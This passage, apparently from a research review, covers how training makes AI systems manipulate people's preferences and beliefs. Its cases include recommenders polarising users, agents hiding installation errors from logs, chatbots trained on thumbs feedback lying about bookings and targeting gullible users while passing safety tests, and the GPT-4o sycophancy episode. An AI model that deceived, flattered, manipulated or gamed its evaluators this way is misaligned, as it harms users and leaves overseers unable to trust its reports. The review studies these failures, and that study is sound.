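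The paper applies both objectives to a variant of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a human and a robot make soup together. The player can enjoy putting onions in pots, delivering finished soups, or a mix of both, and doing either task makes them enjoy it more. If the player starts out caring only about deliveries, a robot maximising real-time reward has an incentive to make them enjoy the onion task, because each soup needs three onions but only one delivery. It can block the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions. A robot that scores everything by the player's initial wants has the opposite incentive. It blocks the player from putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would help the team, because one onion would be enough to make the player start enjoying the task.

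Scoring an AI by what a person initially wants can also cause that person to change. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the man becomes averse to the life of a poet once he has it. An AI that serves his original ambition persuades him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him, although each further step scores −10 by his new standards. Carroll and colleagues note that the AI would behave the same way however negative this number was.

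### What the planning horizon does

Bob is safe from an AI that looks only two steps ahead, and some researchers had recommended a short horizon as a solution. Others had found cases in which looking only one step ahead creates an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by noting that the horizon affects several things at once.

A longer horizon gives the agent more ways to influence someone. If it takes twenty steps to teach a person a difficult idea or get them hooked on a game, an agent that trains in ten-step episodes can't discover how to do it. A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to make up for the reward it loses while influencing someone, as it does with Bob. The researchers prove this for a simple class of DR-MDPs, with only two cognitive states, no chance events and no way for the person to change back. If the average reward per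 step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an agent maximising real-time reward will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough. The agent gives up reward once, to change the person, and can then get the higher average reward for the rest of the horizon.

But a long horizon can also remove an incentive to mislead. A misleading headline earns a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click serves the headline anyway, while one that optimizes over a longer period accounts for the later loss and avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. However, the same change may allow a system to learn ways of making people addicted that it couldn't have learned by optimizing one click at a time.

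An agent can have an incentive to influence the person only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the agent has to stick with its first choice. Inaction earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, and so on, falling by 1 each step. After five steps, influence has earned a total of 4 and inaction 5. Influence is ahead from the sixth step, when the totals are 10 and 6, through the fifteenth. By the sixteenth, it has earned 15 and inaction 16. Testing this agent only at horizons of five and twenty steps would therefore miss the incentive.

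It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose recommendations one at a time, each time picking the video it predicted would lead to the most watch time over the whole session. Suppose engineers deploy such a system, record the sessions, retrain the predictor on them and repeat. Each round, the predictor learns which videos lead to long sessions given how the system now behaves, and the system then favours those videos. This process is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, so with accurate enough predictions it would approach the best long-term policy, even though nobody programmed the system to plan. Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate predictions are hard to get in practice, and that real platforms also filter and reorder what the system selects.

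### Eight candidate objectives

Changing the horizon doesn't settle which of a person's standards should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers. The last column of the table shows how Bob is treated under each one if he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Flaw | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's standards at that step | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to satisfy | Influences him if the horizon is above two steps |
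| Final reward | Every step by the person's standards at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay | Influences him even with a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | Every step by the person's standards at the start | Locks those standards in, and may still change the person or make them miserable | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the standards the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural path, and can still cause bad influence | Leaves him alone |
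| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how the person's standards develop | May allow little except inaction | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the person's current standards | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of standards that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the standards, and serving them can still move the person away from them | Depends on the choice |
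| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction | Leaves him alone |

Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers most resembles final reward, though the match depends on what one counts as a step.

An objective that leaves Bob alone can still be unsafe. An AI optimizing either initial reward or natural shifts reward pushes the reluctant poet into poetry, and one optimizing myopic reward serves clickbait. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all of these outcomes, but in most of the paper's examples they do so by making the AI do nothing.

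The researchers propose ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if no version of the person would prefer the AI to have done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his natural self would prefer it to any conspiracy content.

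### Teaching, advice and manipulation

Teachers, doctors and friends also change what people want, and people are often grateful for it. A good tutor, for example, makes at least some pupils more interested in mathematics. Removing all such influence would therefore remove much of what makes some AI systems worth having, which is a serious drawback of the cautious objectives in the table.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. When she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and inaction 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge 100 and inaction −100, and she then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. These ratings are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the states, actions and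 rewards must treat the two cases alike.

A fuller model could distinguish these two kinds of influence, for instance by recording whether the AI changes someone by telling them falsehoods. The researchers concede that their argument depends partly on what the model omits, but they doubt that designers could ever elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. A general-purpose assistant would also encounter far more kinds of influence than these two.

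Philosophers have proposed tests for when it is acceptable to nudge someone. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. This test doesn't protect Bob, since he is delighted with his new beliefs. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that the test can mislead when the nudge has changed the person's preferences, and proposed that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea to whole policies. It protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana, because she doesn't approve while she is tired. Carroll and colleagues consider Diana's case hard to assess, since respecting her autonomy might mean leaving her on the couch.

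*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, looks instead at how the influence comes about, and organises existing definitions of manipulation around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so increases its reward. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it has nothing like human consciousness. This distinguishes systematic influence from an accident. Influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.

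Harm is the hardest of the four to use here, because influenced Bob denies that anyone has harmed him. Calling the change harmful requires first deciding which Bob to believe. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* leaves harm out of its proposed definition. Under that definition, a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and does so intentionally and covertly.

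By this definition, the household assistant is manipulating its owner if it steers her towards an addictive game to raise its scores and she doesn't realise why, however happy she is. If she has asked for help cutting down on sugar and can see why it keeps suggesting fruit, it isn't manipulating her, even though her tastes may change.

Covertness is the most disputed part of the definition of manipulation. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* objects that clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. Someone who sulks openly until a friend gives in hides nothing. Most people know that an addictive app is designed to hold their attention, but knowing this doesn't free them from it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires. Many definitions still include it. *DISARM-ing the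 Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the system hides from the user. If a designer relied on this definition alone, they could add a disclosure notice so that the system no longer counted as manipulative, and leave in place its incentive to change what the user wants.

### Wishes about one's own wishes

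In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how they do so. They think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often to be useful. Their limits are *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how one's own preferences change, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. The AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that respect five such constraints.

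One constraint is that the AI should avoid setting a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against each other. Such a conflict can arise when someone works longer hours to support their family until the work harms the family. Looking back at the end, the person should also endorse the whole course of events. The AI shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's wants, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their future options open.

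The remaining constraint, bounded influence, limits how far the AI may move someone. It uses the measure

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where θ_t now stands for the person's preferences at time t. The two terms in brackets are what those preferences would be on average under the AI's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀, and d is the distance between them. The total of Δ over all steps must stay within a fixed budget, and Δ must also stay under a cap at every step. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, although as written it limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any moment.

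Looking back from the end does not protect Bob, because once influenced he happily endorses everything that happened to him. Final reward has the same weakness. The constraints that matter most in his case are therefore the limit on influence and, if the conspiracy theories are false, the rule about factual errors. How much the limit allows depends on the baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, a tight limit also stops Diana's trainer. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, which would allow much more change.

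The researchers leave the baseline, the budget and the distance measure for others to choose, and say that these choices involve value judgements. They also concede that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and the researchers chose the five constraints themselves, so a particular user might not share them. It does let designers state their judgements about acceptable influence, which a single reward total hides.

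### Recommender systems, simulated and real

Much of the earlier work on these incentives concerned recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), trained a media recommender on simulated users with Q-learning, the method used in the parents gridworld. The recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because it could then cater to that polarisation and have its later recommendations succeed more consistently.

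Micah Carroll and colleagues had tried to measure and reduce such effects in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on simulated users' histories to predict how a recommender would change those users' preferences. They then compared the predicted changes with those under a baseline, such as random recommendations, and penalised the recommender when the two differed too much. This penalty discourages welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. The two studies show that ordinary training can produce a recommender that finds and exploits a way to change users when one exists. Because the simulated users change according to rules the researchers wrote, the studies can't establish how easily real people change.

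Real platforms affect people. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The researchers chose that change in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a recommender would find such a change by pursuing reward. Kanwal and Tran also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. That study compared having Facebook with not having it, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from the effects of everything else on the site.

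Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders learn mainly from quick, emotional reactions because these are frequent and easy to predict. Users' behavior then becomes training data, which changes what the system shows them next. She cites research in which ranking by engagement amplified divisive content and left users less satisfied. This is good evidence that clicks are a poor guide to what people want, but it doesn't closely resemble Bob's case. If a platform had changed its users' wants to suit its feed, we would expect them to be more satisfied. Lower satisfaction fits better with a system that exploits impulses people already have.

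Lerman also notes that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health, although meta-analyses consistently find that the two are correlated. Carroll and colleagues likewise leave open whether current recommenders have found harmful long-term ways to influence people. Most of these systems officially optimise only for short-term engagement, but repeated retraining on long-term measures could still lead them towards such strategies. Click records alone can't show whether a recommender has changed what people want, because a user whose preferences it changed may click on the same things as one whose existing preferences it predicted well. Researchers would also need to ask people what they want on reflection, and compare their answers over time with those of similar people who saw a different feed.

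## Incentives to change what the person sees and believes

Bob's standards changed after he saw conspiracy theories, but an agent can also earn better ratings by changing what a person thinks has happened, even if their standards stay the same. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball throughout, but they sometimes gave positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball because they thought it was holding it.

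In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what training does under partial observability, when the person judging the agent sees only part of what it did. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Christiano and colleagues scaled up in 2017.

### How a person rates what they can't see

In the model, the agent sees the full state of the world at every step, while the person sees only an observation of it. A software assistant might run hundreds of commands, for example, while its user reads a short log. From the log the person forms a belief, which gives a probability to each sequence of events that might have taken place. They then judge the log by averaging over these possibilities:

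G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here s is the sequence of events that actually happened, and o is what the person saw of it. B(s′ | o) is the probability the person assigns to a possible sequence s′ after seeing o. G(s′) is the total reward s′ deserves by the person's own standards, which never change in this model. G_obs measures how good the actual sequence looks to the person.

The person compares pairs of logs, and their choices follow Christiano and colleagues' comparison formula, with G_obs as each log's total. But the reward model is trained as if the person had judged everything the agent did. It therefore learns G_obs, and the policy learns to make its runs look as good as possible on average.

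Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't average over possibilities this neatly. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The paper defines two errors for any run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the run looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

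E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

An agent can improve its ratings by increasing the overestimation error or by reducing the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues define a failure corresponding to each, comparing the agent's policy with the one that is truly best for the person. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the person. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but is truly worse, because it gives up something the person values to make a good impression.

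Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both failures in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using a child whose parents have asked for a clean house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents notice it, is overjustification. This slows the cleaning and disturbs the parents, who are trying to watch television.

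Neither definition requires intent, unlike the definition of manipulation in the previous section. Emmons explains that the researchers wanted to cover an agent that learns by trial and error which behaviour earns better feedback, without modelling what the person believes. Some recent systems do seem to take the grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that, late in training, a model in OpenAI's o3 line fabricated reports at a rate that depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded.

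### A hidden failure in numbers

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The CUDA installation may fail. The user reads only the log, and the agent can either leave error messages visible there or add a short instruction that discards them.

If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failure. Let h be the user's probability that the agent hid a failure, and let r be the extra harm the user sees in hiding one.

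| What happens | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CUDA installs | Success message | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the agent reports it | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Nothing | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| The agent stops after the drivers | Nothing | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |

The last two rows look equally good because they produce the same log. Suppose r is 1, the installation works half the time, and the user thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not, so h is 0.5. A silent log then looks worth −2, although a hidden failure is worth −5. The agent's options compare as follows.

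| Policy | True average | How good it looks on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

The user would be best off with the honest attempt, but training selects the policy that hides errors.

The honest and dishonest attempts differ only when the installation fails. An honest failure looks worth −4, and a hidden one looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). Honesty therefore earns the better rating when

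h > 5 / (5 + r)

With r equal to 1, the user has to be more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. This threshold falls if the user minds concealment more, to 50 per cent when r is 5 and 20 per cent when r is 20. The chance that the installation works doesn't affect it. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated user, and the agents switched from hiding errors to reporting them at exactly the threshold the formula gives. This confirms the calculation, but it isn't evidence about how suspicious real users are.

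The threshold is for the user's suspicion, not the chance of catching the agent. The paper doesn't model inspections, but the same calculation can include them. If an inspection exposes a hidden failure with probability c, leading the user to rate it at its true value of −5, and the user otherwise remains 50 per cent suspicious, a hidden failure looks worth −5c − 2(1 − c) on average. This falls below −4 when c is more than two-thirds. If the user isn't suspicious of silent logs, inspections have to catch more than five-sixths of hidden failures before honesty is the better choice for the agent.

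### Why one of the two failures must occur

The paper's Theorem 4.5 applies when the same events always produce the same observation. Suppose training finds a policy that looks best but isn't truly best, and the truly best policies don't look as good. Then, compared with any truly best policy, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof rests on the fact that, for every run,

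E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G

The same equation holds for averages over a policy's runs. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That requires a higher average overestimation error or a lower average underestimation error than the best policy has. In the first case, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. In the second, it shows overjustification, because it is also truly worse.

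In the CUDA example, hiding errors makes the agent look one point better but leaves the user half a point worse off. The gap between apparent and actual performance therefore grows by 1.5 points. All of this increase is overestimation, because half of the runs end in a hidden failure that looks three points better than it is.

The theorem doesn't show how large the loss will be. It also doesn't show that training will reach the policy that looks best, because it compares finished policies. But the proof uses RLHF only to establish that the agent maximises how good things look, so Emmons expects the same trade-off wherever an agent maximises a person's estimate of its performance.

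### What suspicion costs

Too much suspicion can also lead the agent to choose badly, so the threshold does not mean that raters should be as suspicious as possible. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. If the user is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, although it is really worth 1. Trying CUDA looks worth −2.86 on average if the agent hides errors and −2.5 if it shows them. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, and reports the failure, to avoid a silent log. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 3.5 points worse off on average.

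In another example, no level of trust produces the right behaviour. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can go on to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The installation works half the time, and by default the log mentions NumPy only if it fails. The agent can also print a long log that proves success. The user would rather not read it, so printing it takes one point off the score when the installation succeeds. The scores below treat having Python alone as zero.

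| Policy | True average | How good it looks if the user is 90% sure that silence means success | How good it looks if the user is 10% sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If the user is more than 30 per cent sure that silence means success, the agent skips the installation, because the user gives it credit for work it never did. If the user is more suspicious than that, the agent produces the long log instead. The quiet installation never looks best to the user, because it looks the same as skipping the job when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

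Filan describes overjustification as a loss that people suffer because they have reason to worry about deception. Emmons agrees but also finds it hopeful, because an agent that people underrate has an incentive to show them what it has done well. Setting the right level of suspicion is difficult. The agent learns to justify itself if raters think it is probably deceiving them, and to deceive them if they think deception is very unlikely. Raters also have to update their beliefs as training changes the agent's policy.

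Lang and colleagues prove that the problem would disappear on average if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. The person would still misjudge individual runs, but the errors would cancel out. But someone who knew the policy that well could work out how good it was without looking at any logs.

### Why more ratings don't help

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error, but the error here is systematic. In the first CUDA example, a silent log looks worth −2 to the user and an open failure −4, so by the comparison formula the user prefers the silent log about 88 per cent of the time. If they knew that the silent log concealed a failure, they would prefer it only about 27 per cent of the time. With a million more comparisons, the estimate of 88 per cent would be more precise but no closer to 27. Lang and colleagues therefore prove their result for a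 reward model trained on unlimited data.

Changing how the person chooses between logs wouldn't generally help either. In one example from the paper, two outcomes look identical to the person, but the better one is slightly harder to reach. If the person favours that appearance, the agent pursues the worse outcome because it produces the appearance more reliably. If the person chooses against it, the agent avoids both outcomes, so no pattern of choices leads the agent to the better one.

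### What a correct model of the person's view would repair

Training could instead account for what the person believed when they gave the rating. Emmons gives the example of a screen that swaps red and blue. If a viewer keeps choosing what looks blue, a system trained the standard way infers that they like red, the actual colour. A system that accounted for the swap would infer that they like blue.

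Lang and colleagues tested this idea by building the simulated user's exact beliefs into the training process. In the NumPy example, it worked for both the trusting and the suspicious user. Skipping NumPy is worth zero on the scale used above, which can be inferred from the other logs. If a user rates silence at 4.5 and is 90 per cent sure that it means success, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 divided by 0.9, or 5. The agent therefore learned to install NumPy quietly.

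The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has turned off error messages. The ratings show only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. If the user thinks they are equally likely and rates success at 11, both could be worth 11, or success with error messages turned off could be worth 21 and ordinary success only 1. An agent that learned the second set of values would keep hiding errors, even if its model of the user's beliefs was correct. In the tests, the agent with the correct model still hid errors when the installation had an even chance of working. When the chance was 10 per cent, it correctly stopped after installing the drivers, but the researchers attributed this to luck because the ratings were ambiguous there too.

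Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of differences that can't be resolved from ratings. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake in the model of the person's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values. When some ambiguity remains, a system can fit all the ratings perfectly and still choose a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

Nobody can write down the probability that a real person gives to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Given the information that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, the system can credit the positive feedback to grasping rather than hovering in front of the ball. This recovers the person's values if their beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate the features. It fails if,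 for example, they always believe that two features occur in the same proportion, because their ratings can't be used to determine which of the two they like.

Lang and Forré concede that engineers don't have a list of the features people use, and suggest adapting large AI models to supply a substitute. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that existing methods of this kind require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, an approach that doesn't extend to open-ended tasks.

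### Letting the person see more

Developers can also give raters better information. Emmons suggests tools for checking what an agent did on a computer or the internet, although these cost money to build and take raters' time. Such tools more directly help raters who lack information than raters who see everything but can't judge it.

Some of the information a person lacks when giving feedback only becomes available later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' specifications. Customers scored zero for buying nothing, minus one for buying an unsuitable product, and up to one for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. When training used ratings given right after the conversation, customer satisfaction rose but customers' scores fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution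 a customer wanted, when neither did.

The researchers then showed the raters a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs, before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and true gains now rose together. The simulation doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. A language model supplied the training ratings, but a separate study with human participants also favoured the new method. The method protects only against consequences that the simulation shows.

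### When the agent can change how people interpret evidence

Lang and colleagues assume that the agent can't change how the person interprets a log. They also leave out anything the agent tells the person directly, giving the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are rising in value.

An agent that talks to its rater can change how the rater interprets the evidence, as well as the evidence itself. In the CUDA example with r equal to 1, a user who is 90 per cent suspicious of silent logs rates them at −4.4. If the agent persuades the user that silence almost always means it stopped safely, and suspicion falls to 10 per cent, the user rates the same log at 0.4, and the agent gains 4.8 points without changing anything on the computer.

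A causal influence diagram shows this incentive by drawing arrows from causes to effects, linking the agent's actions to its reward through the variables between them. If a path from an action to the reward passes through a variable, the agent may have a reason to control that variable. Here the path runs from what the agent says to what the person believes, then to the feedback and the reward. In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat the intended reward as fixed, so an agent can learn about it by an uninfluenceable process. But if the intended reward is whatever the person currently judges to be best, and the agent can change the beliefs behind that judgement, the process becomes riggable.

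An agent may also have an incentive to keep people's beliefs from changing. Suppose shareholders tell an AI to run their company for profit, but would ask it to cut emissions if they learned how much the company pollutes. If the AI plans to protect its current goal, it has a reason to show them false emissions data, because accurate data would rightly lead them to change their instructions.

Developers can't remove every influence on people's beliefs, because people have to learn what an agent did before they can give useful feedback. But developers can use people's later feedback only to train a new agent, so that the original agent gains nothing from persuading them. The new agent still learns from feedback based on any false beliefs people now hold, and this method doesn't suit an assistant that has to learn from corrections during a conversation.

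## Evidence from language models trained on user feedback

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. The clicks are free for the company to collect, and training on them could make an assistant better match what its users want. But the assistant may have influenced the user before the user clicks. Most theoretical work on these incentives uses small examples with a few fixed actions. With language models, researchers can test whether ordinary training produces the same strategies in open conversation.

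### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used a form of online learning: they adjusted the model to make the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

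The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

| Setting | Starting prompts | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Wants support for a harmful habit or plan | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | Lie about the booking, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
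| Action advice | 25,600 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model rarely did anything seriously harmful, though it already tended to agree with users' politics and sometimes gave bad advice about risky choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

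The booking setting is an everyday version of the hidden CUDA failure from the previous section. The user can't see the tool's error message and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. If the model falsely confirms the booking, it gets a good rating immediately, and the conversation ends before the user can discover that they have no ticket.

The problem doesn't depend on one model or one algorithm. Harmful behaviour also increased in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model. A simpler method, which trains the model only to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

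### Singling out susceptible users

Users of a therapy chatbot are unlikely to all reward it for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The model could get good ratings from "gameable" users by harmful means, while the others gave good ratings only for sound advice. Each conversation began with a short profile that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

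When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 2.88 points. Encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.06, a change that a company looking at its average rating would hardly notice. The model therefore earns the highest average rating by telling the two groups apart.

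The model could learn to identify gameable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In one variation, half the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not, and it learned this faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

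In another variation, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the model had to work out during the conversation which kind it was talking to. It made more mistakes in this version, and behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the rest.

### Safety tests and attempted repairs

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no difference from the original model. The test questions don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so the model answers them much as it would answer an ordinary user.

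The researchers tried to prevent the problem by mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. But they improved the models' scores on the public tests, which could lead a developer to think the problem was fixed.

Another approach used a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one that rated harm on a finer scale and one that trained the model against the rejected conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking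 setting, the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to discourage the user from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this, and the user would be less likely to notice it.

These results come from simulated users, and parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and in the action-advice setting, users who take the harmful action have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. The researchers also wrote the instructions that made gameable users respond as they did. The experiments show what behavior training can produce when some users reward harmful answers. They don't measure how many real users do so or how often a deployed chatbot would exploit them.

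Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which real people judged a model's answers and similar effects appeared in lower-stakes tasks. Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to exploit than the judgements of paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it but may have a lot about its user.

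### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

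OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model uses memory, and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

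Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would in future block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good.

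The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to pass. The testers instead assessed whether the model behaved as the company had intended.

The episode shows that a widely used model can become noticeably more sycophantic and still pass its developer's checks. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the increase in sycophancy, because several things changed at once and the company reported no experiment removing only that signal.

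### What people approve of in real conversations

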